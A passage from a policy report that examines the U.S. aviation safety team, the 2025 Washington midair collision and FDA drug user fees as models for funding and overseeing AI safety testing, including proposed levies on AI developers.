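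The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) dates the 83% fall to 1998–2008 but gives no calculation. The figure must come from averages over longer periods, a model, or both, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* show one death in 1998 and three in 2008.

The team certainly used a model for a similar claim. Matthews reported that its measures had cut the risk by 73% by the end of the government's 2007 financial year. The team's committee got this figure by estimating how much of the risk of past accidents the measures in place by then would have removed. This method is reasonable for choosing between projects, but it is a weak test of success because if the experts overrated a measure at the start, the estimated result will also be too high.

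Counting actual deaths avoids that problem, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. US airlines had 76 deaths in 2005-2008, which is 90% fewer than the 795 in 1994-1997 but only 38% fewer than the 123 in 1990-1993. Neither comparison adjusts for the growth in traffic. Governments tend to set up safety commissions after unusually bad years, and ordinary years usually follow whether or not the commission achieves anything. The team's own baseline, which starts in 1987, is less distorted by this effect than a baseline made up of the years that alarmed the public.

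Flying was also getting safer everywhere. A study reported by Werfelman (2024) found that the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had fallen by about half every decade for five decades. Flight Safety Foundation figures from the same research put the risk at one in 1.3 million for 1988-1997 and one in 2.7 million for 1998-2007. If the US risk would have halved anyway, the trend accounts for 50 of the 83 percentage points. The remaining 33 are still impressive, because the risk ended at about a third of the level that the trend alone would have produced.

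That comparison could be unfair to the team. GAO's figures show little improvement in the US accident rate before 1998, so a halving was not certain. Other countries also copied the team's work, and China committed to 27 of its measures, so the worldwide trend may partly reflect the team's success.

Better aircraft probably account for only part of such a quick change. Bozin pointed out that many of the airliners that would fly in 2007 had already been built, and most of the rest had been designed. New equipment and training for the existing fleet could take effect faster than new aircraft could. The effect of regulation is harder to separate from the team's work, since the FAA made the terrain system compulsory. In March 1997, before the team existed, the FAA had also put scheduled aircraft with 10 to 30 seats under the stricter rules for large airliners.

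The FAA credits the fall to the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Nobody can divide the credit precisely, because fatal accidents are too rare to show the effect of a single measure. GAO recommended tracking the smaller incidents that usually come before an accident. In 2000 it found that, of the programme's five working groups that had begun to put measures in place, only one had a numerical way to judge them.

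It is easier to show that the work was worth its cost than to show how much of the credit it deserves. Matthews put the cost of the team's plan at $540m over 13 years, or about $42m a year, for government and industry combined. The team estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and that its plan would reduce this to $32, saving more than $670m a year. Even a tenth of that saving would exceed the plan's annual cost.

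### Learning from flights that land safely

As crashes became rarer, the team had fewer to learn from. Around 2008 the FAA and the industry began to pool data from ordinary flights in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. It combines records from aircraft and air traffic control with voluntary reports from pilots, mechanics and other staff. By 2018 its members included 46 scheduled airlines, and the operators that supplied data accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations. The team's 22 most recent safety measures had all drawn on the programme.

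The pooled data also revealed a problem with the terrain warning system, the team's first success. Pilots reported that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and they were starting to take its warnings less seriously. Analysts identified the conditions that caused the false alarms, the team agreed on two measures to reduce them, and reports of false alarms fell. A single airline might have dismissed a few false alarms as oddities, but the pattern was easier to see in data from many airlines.

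Airlines and their staff would share much less if the information could be used against them. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it. The crew spoke freely to investigators, who learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, leaving only the taxiway lit. A pilot who expected punishment might have said nothing, and the next crew could have made the same mistake.

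The FAA doesn't punish honest errors of this kind, though it still takes legal action over reckless or deliberate violations. A federal law also lets it keep voluntary safety reports from the public, even in response to freedom of information requests. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) set out the rules. Team members can't pass on one another's sensitive data without the owner's consent.

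These protections also limit what passengers can learn. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would keep secret even whether a particular airline had adopted a recommended measure, so passengers could not choose an airline that had adopted it or avoid one that had refused. The proposal would allow the FAA to publish summaries that don't identify anyone, and it would not protect reports of crimes, falsified records or reckless conduct.

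The team's safety measures are voluntary, but the FAA can still put pressure on airlines in private. Its inspectors check whether each airline has assessed the risks that the team identified, and may increase their surveillance of one that hasn't. AI companies that share safety findings with government testers face no comparable follow-up under the agreements announced so far.

### Why rivals helped one another

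An airline could lose business because of a rival's mistakes, which gave it a reason to help that rival avoid them. A crash at one airline can benefit another if frightened passengers switch, but passengers who can't tell which airlines are safe may fly less altogether. Thirteen fatal accidents in 30 months were hard to blame on a single careless company.

Companies that outsiders can't tell apart share a reputation, much as fishing boats share a stock of fish, and each can damage it while bearing only part of the loss. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a reputation commons in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002). The companies can make themselves easier to tell apart, so that a careless one suffers alone, or they can cooperate to raise everyone's standards. The airlines chose to cooperate, and keeping each airline's record secret makes it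 harder for a careful airline to stand out.

The best evidence on such cooperation comes from the chemical industry, and it is discouraging. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes for safer and cleaner operation. In its early years, nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that failed to.

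*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to be members, and members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. A poor performer has more to gain from a respectable label, and if the label is easy to get and nobody enforces the rules, it can benefit without changing much.

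Responsible Care may still have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. Together, the two studies suggest that a scheme can reassure investors without improving its members' conduct.

The chemical evidence is limited because the trade association required its members to take part, so the pattern partly reflects which companies already belonged. Emissions are also an imperfect measure because the programme covered accidents too. But Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* and reached a similar conclusion. They found that a forestry programme that could expel members for breaking its rules avoided attracting the worst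 polluters.

The aviation team also relies on voluntary action, but it differs from early Responsible Care in two ways. Nearly the whole industry takes part, so membership does not mainly attract companies with something to hide. The FAA can also inspect every airline and turn an agreed measure into law. A voluntary AI scheme with neither feature would be more like Responsible Care, and joining it would be poor evidence that a company is careful.

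### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a route that crossed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter following the riverbank would pass about 75 feet below a landing airplane. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the route's maximum.

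The danger had been visible in the data for years. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates air accidents, found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically (Michigan Public, 2025).

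In another count, the NTSB used the FAA's flight-tracking data for two helicopter routes from January 2018 to February 2025. It found 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, its chairwoman's testimony to Congress (Homendy, 2026). One of the places where encounters clustered was the crash site. The two counts differ partly because the FAA had no agreed definition of a close encounter, which would also have made it harder to tell whether the problem was getting worse.

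The FAA had the data. FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying that the larger count came from a voluntary safety reporting system, so people had reported the danger as intended. But Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that the FAA reviewed near-collisions one at a time. A single encounter that ends safely looks like proof that the pilots coped, and the total is needed to see that they will eventually fail to. The FAA was also supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but investigators found no evidence that it had done so for Washington.

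The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that the FAA also did not act on recommendations from local air traffic controllers and helicopter operators. The Army did not routinely analyse flight data from its helicopters near major airports, so it missed how often they flew above the permitted height. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below that height kept them clear of airplanes. Only one of four pilots interviewed from the airline involved knew the helicopter routes in any detail.

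False alarms were part of the problem here too. The controllers' collision warning sounded during 18 radio transmissions in the half hour before the crash. Earlier research had estimated that 81% to 87% of such warnings were nuisance alarms, and controllers at the airport described them as common. The pooled data had helped fix the same weakness in the terrain warning system, but that did not lead the FAA to fix it in its own control towers.

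The team's method may have contributed to the oversight, because it began by ranking hazards by how many people they had killed. Midair collisions accounted for only 1.2 of the 43.9 planeloads lost between 1987 and 2000, under 3% of the risk. Such a ranking suits hazards that kill people regularly, but it can give low priority to a disaster that hasn't happened yet. GAO had warned in 2000 that past accidents might not predict future ones. The team later moved on to studying incidents, and the Washington encounters were the kind of early sign it hoped to find.

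The FAA's two roles, regulating airlines and running air traffic control, probably explain more. When airlines needed terrain warnings, the FAA could order the slow ones to buy them. In Washington, the FAA had drawn the helicopter route and ran the control tower, so it had to find fault with itself. The NTSB, which can investigate and recommend but can't compel, had long urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In November 2024, responding to a recommendation about passenger-carrying operators, the FAA said its existing requirements were adequate. Investigators later calculated that such equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received.

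NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of the route and the failure to review it among the main causes. It names the lack of effective data sharing and analysis between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

### What changed by 2026

The FAA closed the dangerous part of the helicopter route in March 2025, six weeks after the crash. It then searched for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, but left Washington out. In January 2026 it told the NTSB that it had analysed Washington separately, but it had not handed over the results by the time investigators finished their report.

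On 27 January 2026, the day the NTSB met to decide the cause of the collision, FAA (2026) announced the largest reorganisation in its history. A new safety office would run a single risk management system across the agency, replacing departments' separate measures. The U.S. Aviation Safety Team had already begun to bring the airline team, its counterparts for private aircraft and helicopters, and the pooled data programme under one leadership. A shared registry is meant to track each hazard from the first report until it is resolved. Putting helicopters and airliners under the same body addresses an obvious gap, but the registry will help only if someone has a duty to act on the hazards it lists.

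The NTSB wants more of the information made public. It recommended that the FAA define "close encounter" and publish a database of where such encounters happen. It also asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit whether the FAA's air traffic facilities share data with outside operators, and to publish the results. The FAA's 2025 proposal, by contrast, would keep entries in the new registry secret until the team's leaders had confirmed and approved them.

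The FAA can meet both aims if it treats the two kinds of data differently. A pilot's account of a mistake needs protection, but flight-tracking data exist whether or not anyone volunteers them, so publishing a count of close encounters from them would not discourage anyone from reporting. With such a count, airlines, local officials or journalists could have asked why aircraft kept passing so close together beside the airport, even while the FAA was reviewing the cases one by one.

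## Drug user fees, by which companies pay for public safety review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can be sold in the United States, has charged companies for its drug reviews since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. The fees now cover more than three quarters of the cost of those reviews. The arrangement resembles a partnership because the industry negotiates what the FDA will do in return. Unlike the AI companies in the earlier cases, drug companies can't decline to contribute. This largely solves the free-rider problem, but it makes the FDA depend on money from the industry it regulates.

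### Why drug companies agreed to pay

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and regulators abroad approved 70% of new medicines before the FDA did, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The agency had too few reviewers. Patients with AIDS and other fatal diseases had protested that they could not wait for new drugs.

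Delay was also expensive for companies, because a drug's patent keeps running during the review. A drug that will earn $500m a year loses about $42m in protected sales for every month of delay. At today's rates, the fee for reviewing it is about $4.6m, or just over three days' sales. Companies had resisted earlier fee proposals because they feared Congress would cut the FDA's budget by the same amount. They accepted the 1992 law because it promised additional money for the FDA and faster decisions.

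Reviews got much faster. The Chamber puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones, which cover drugs that could greatly improve on existing treatment. It calls the faster reviews a direct result of the fees. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it compares an average with a median. A few very slow reviews would raise a median much less than an average, but the improvement is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

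### What companies pay and what they get

*FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, gives the fees for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

| Fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,600,753 |
| Application that doesn't need clinical data | $2,300,376 |
| Annual programme fee for each approved product | $416,857 |

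The FDA sets the fees to reach a total revenue target, with 80% coming from annual fees and 20% from application fees. Relying mostly on annual fees makes its income steadier, since the number of applications varies a good deal. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small company can get a waiver for its first application. In the year to September 2025, companies paid no fee for 43% of applications, counting half-fee applications as halves, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

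A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug. The money goes into a common pool, so no reviewer's salary depends on a particular applicant.

In return, the FDA promises to meet deadlines. After an initial 60-day check, it aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. Including the check, these deadlines come to 12 and 8 months, the same as the medians that the Chamber reports, which suggests that reviewers often use nearly all the time they have. The FDA can also meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a list of problems to fix.

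### Whether the fees replaced public money

Congress attached three conditions to prevent the fees from replacing public funding. The FDA can collect and spend the fees only if its general budget for salaries and expenses stays at or above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. Congress must set the fee total in each year's spending law. The FDA must also spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation.

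The third condition required $288m of public spending on drug review in the year to September 2025, and the FDA spent $399m. Public funding was therefore 39% higher in real terms than in 1997, so the fees have not simply replaced it, but they have paid for most of the growth in the programme's spending. Fees covered 7% of the programme's costs in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36bn out of $1.76bn.

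Congress might have provided more public money if the fees had not existed, but nobody can measure how much more. Congress could also now cut the public money for drug review by $111m, or 28%, without breaking the third condition. It could cut the FDA's general budget for salaries and expenses by more than half without breaking the first.

### Life-years gained and lost

In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis of the fees in the *Journal of Public Economics*, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated how much sooner drugs reached patients because of the fees, and what the extra time on the market was worth to companies and consumers. By their estimate, companies gained $7bn to $11bn. Consumers gained $7bn to $20bn, depending on how much market power patents gave the companies. They converted the combined gain of $14bn to $31bn into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, valuing each year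 at $100,000.

To estimate the harm from the fees, Philipson and colleagues looked at drugs that companies had submitted in the programme's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 life-years because of these drugs. They called this an extreme upper bound because it includes harm that some of the drugs would have caused even after a slower review.

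On these figures, faster access saved at least two and a half times as many life-years as were lost to unsafe drugs. But the estimate of benefits includes company profits, which are not health gains. The consumers' share is worth 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, and the lower figure is only a quarter above the estimate of harm.

The method also estimates health benefits from what people and their insurers pay for drugs, so it would count a heavily advertised drug that does little good as a large benefit. The figure of 56,000 life-years is an upper bound only on the harm from withdrawn drugs, because it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings. The analysis still gives reasonable grounds to think the fees did more good than harm in their first decade, but it can't show whether the same money could have paid for equally fast reviews with fewer unsafe drugs.

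### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his colleagues studied that trade-off in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the same year. They found that once the deadlines took effect, FDA approvals began to cluster in the last weeks before them. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

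| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company discontinued a version of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. For example, if 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the first row would imply a rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline, but the true rate could be from under 3% to 36%. The third row is also weak evidence about safety, because companies discontinue versions of a drug for commercial reasons too.

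FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, and Carpenter's team published corrections but kept its main conclusion. Another objection is that riskier drugs take longer to review, so drugs approved just before the deadline would have more problems even if the deadline did no harm.

Later studies mostly support a link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems, without settling its cause. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut short the final discussions. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new top-level warning or a public alert. Drugs approved close to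 a deadline had such problems about 1.9 times as often as other drugs, and drugs reviewed in under 200 days had them less than half as often.

The result for quick reviews suggests that speed was not the main danger. It is consistent both with easy cases finishing early and with reviewers making worse decisions when time runs out. In 2014 Cassie Frank and colleagues found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the 1992 law were later withdrawn or given a top-level warning, up from 21.2% of those approved before it. This increase also has more than one possible explanation. More drugs may have been unsafe, but the FDA may also have become better at finding problems or quicker to issue warnings.

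These studies mostly concern the deadlines, not the source of the money. Congress could have introduced either one without the other. In 2012, the FDA and the industry gave reviewers more time on new kinds of drug by counting the deadline from the end of the 60-day check instead of from submission. The drugs that Downing and colleagues studied were all approved under the earlier, tighter schedule, so the effect may be smaller now.

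### What the industry gets from the negotiations

Critics of the fees fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Congressional Research Service noted their concern that dependence on the money could affect the impartiality of FDA scientists. Some critics are now senior health officials. Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* reported that Grace Graham, a deputy FDA commissioner, had called for reform to protect public trust, echoing criticism by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, defended the fees as effective.

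Companies' influence is most obvious every five years, when the law expires and the FDA negotiates new commitments with them. Congress has generally accepted the agreed terms unchanged. The latest round took 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. The two sides edited the wording of the commitments together, and the FDA's published minutes show the agency accepting a revision the industry had proposed.

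Patient and consumer groups had a much smaller role. At a two-hour meeting in April 2026, officials gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed agreement. The groups raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to an FDA summary (2026). The next meeting, the seventh in the series, lasted half an hour and confirmed that negotiations with industry were over, according to another FDA summary (2026).

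The industry won at least one clear financial concession. The FDA had proposed a $10m penalty for companies that run a drug's first human tests outside the United States. After the negotiations, this became a fee cut of about $2m for companies that run them in the United States (BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026)). Since the FDA sets its fees to reach a fixed total, other applicants would probably have to make up the difference.

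Most of the other terms concern the review process. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) lists new meetings about factory problems, held before a company applies and after an inspection. The FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, to let a company fix what inspectors found. It would also prioritize questions about the design of a drug's most important trials. An outside assessor would look for ways to avoid unnecessary rejections and missed deadlines.

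Many of these changes would also help patients, because a good drug shouldn't be delayed a year by a problem that one meeting could have solved. None of the changes lowers the legal standard of evidence for approval. Some of the terms would cost companies money. If a drug was exempt from the application fee because it treated a rare disease, its maker would pay half the fee when it first sought approval for the drug to treat a common disease.

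But the agreements have influenced what the FDA can spend its money on. At first it could spend the fees only on reviewing applications, so they paid for faster approvals but not for finding the mistakes that faster approvals might cause. Congress later allowed it to spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale. The early restriction is better evidence of capture than any known decision on a particular drug, because it shows public priorities following what companies were willing to fund.

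### What would happen if the fees lapsed

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA published the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026 and took comments until mid-October. It must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027 (Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026)). In November an FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

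If Congress missed the deadline, the FDA could draw on its reserves. It had $335m available at the end of September 2025, enough for about 11.5 weeks. After that it would have only public money, which pays for 23% of the work. Drug review took up the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff that year. If fees cover the same share of staff costs as of other costs, a long lapse would leave the FDA unable to pay almost 4,000 of them.

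Congress came close to this in 2022. RAPS reported that FDA commissioner Robert Califf told staff the reserves would last about five weeks. Talks had stalled after senators added unrelated measures, such as letting individuals import prescription drugs. The FDA held off sending layoff notices partly because it still had reserves (Roll Call's *Lawmakers strike deal on 'practically clean' FDA user fee bill* (2022)). The president signed the renewal on 30 September, the last possible day.

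The threat of a lapse in the fee program gives Congress a strong reason to accept whatever the FDA and the industry have agreed. It gives companies only limited power over the FDA, because during a lapse their applications would sit unread while their patents ran down. The drug industry needs the service it pays for, whereas a donor to a research fund can withdraw with little harm to itself.

Fees don't guarantee that the FDA can do the work, either, because the government can still dismiss reviewers. In 2025 the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). The FDA collected $98m more in drug fees that year than it spent. Its main drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts meant for extra workload, although total staff time on drug review rose by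 3%. In the proposed terms, the FDA acknowledges "high attrition" of staff and promises regular updates on hiring, according to Brossi, Werner and Klock's *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (2026).

### Compulsory fees and voluntary contributions

Compulsory fees prevent free riding better than voluntary contributions do. A drug company can't leave its rivals to pay, as the firms in the test-suite example could, because it needs the FDA's permission to sell and most companies have to pay a fee to get it. Congress decides which companies are exempt, whereas the people running a voluntary fund can't tell whether a company that stays out is unable or unwilling to pay.

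The fees have also been more predictable than the EPA's core grant to the Health Effects Institute or the Alignment Project's funding. In the 2024 financial year, application fees fell 25% short of the estimate, but annual fees made up nearly all of the difference and the total was only 0.12% short. The next year, the total was 4% short. However, the fees must be renewed every five years, and a failed renewal could stop all the money at once.

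The two funding models are more evenly matched on independence. A single drug company can't withdraw its fees to punish the FDA for rejecting a drug, whereas a donor could withdraw the AI Biosecurity Lab's credits. But the drug industry collectively negotiates over how its regulator works, while a donor usually negotiates over one project. The FDA could not easily refuse to negotiate, because fees fund most of its review budget.

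Congress could keep drug user fees but stop negotiating their terms with companies. Many of the FDA's other fee programmes are permanent. The law on tobacco fees, for instance, fixes the total and divides it among manufacturers and importers largely by market share, with no review deadlines in return. Drug companies would resist such a change because they would lose their influence over the reviews they pay for.

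### Proposals to charge AI developers

Two American proposals from 2026 would allow some fees for AI oversight. One is a draft bill to establish CAISI in law, which Representative Jay Obernolte's office published in June. The office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* says the bill would authorise $100m a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and also let it charge fees. CAISI would also license independent organisations to check AI developers. If it charged those organisations for their licences, developers would probably pay indirectly through higher prices for the checks.

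The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, would create a federal office to oversee frontier AI and let it charge fees to cover the cost of the disclosure statements required from large developers (*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*). These fees would be much narrower than drug user fees, which pay for the review itself. As of September, the bill was still in committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

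Transformer described two further proposals in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. This is the closest match to drug review, because a regulator could charge developers when they apply. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An annual fee would suit this arrangement better, since the evaluators would work there all year. Neither the approvals nor the evaluators require a fee, and Congress could pay for both from taxes.

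### What a small levy would raise

CAISI's budget is so small that even a tiny levy would change what it could do. Suppose the companies paying the levy have combined revenue of $100bn a year.

| Levy on $100bn of revenue | Amount raised each year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10m | CAISI's present budget |
| 0.1% | $100m | The budget in Obernolte's June draft |
| 0.5% | $500m | About a third of the FDA's drug fees |

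A levy of about 0.08% on $100bn of company revenue would pay for an American institute the size of AISI. If revenue were only $50bn, the same rate would raise half as much.

Obernolte's draft defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500m in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. A company at that threshold would pay $500,000 a year under a 0.1% levy on revenue, about a ninth of the fee for one drug application. Smaller companies would pay nothing, much as small drug companies can avoid their first application fee. But a revenue test could miss a developer that trains a dangerous model, uses it only internally and earns little revenue. A levy on computing spending would cover that company, though it would be harder to define.

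The government could charge for each model instead. If it tested 20 models a year, it would have to charge $5m per model, close to the fee for a drug review, to raise $100m. But developers update their models often, and a fee of that size would tempt them to call a new model an update. Annual fees avoid this problem and give testers a steadier income, which is why the FDA collects most of its fees that way.

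AI companies would probably ask for deadlines in return, since a delay could lose them customers. The drug studies are a reason to be cautious about agreeing to deadlines. If testers do have a deadline and find something serious, they should at least be able to extend it without negotiating with the company.

The bigger risk is that Congress sets the public contribution too low at the start. The FDA's minimum is based on what it was spending in 1997. If Congress fixed CAISI's public funding at its current $10m and added a $100m levy, companies would provide 91% of its budget in the first year. Drug companies have not reached that share of the FDA's review costs after more than three decades of paying fees.
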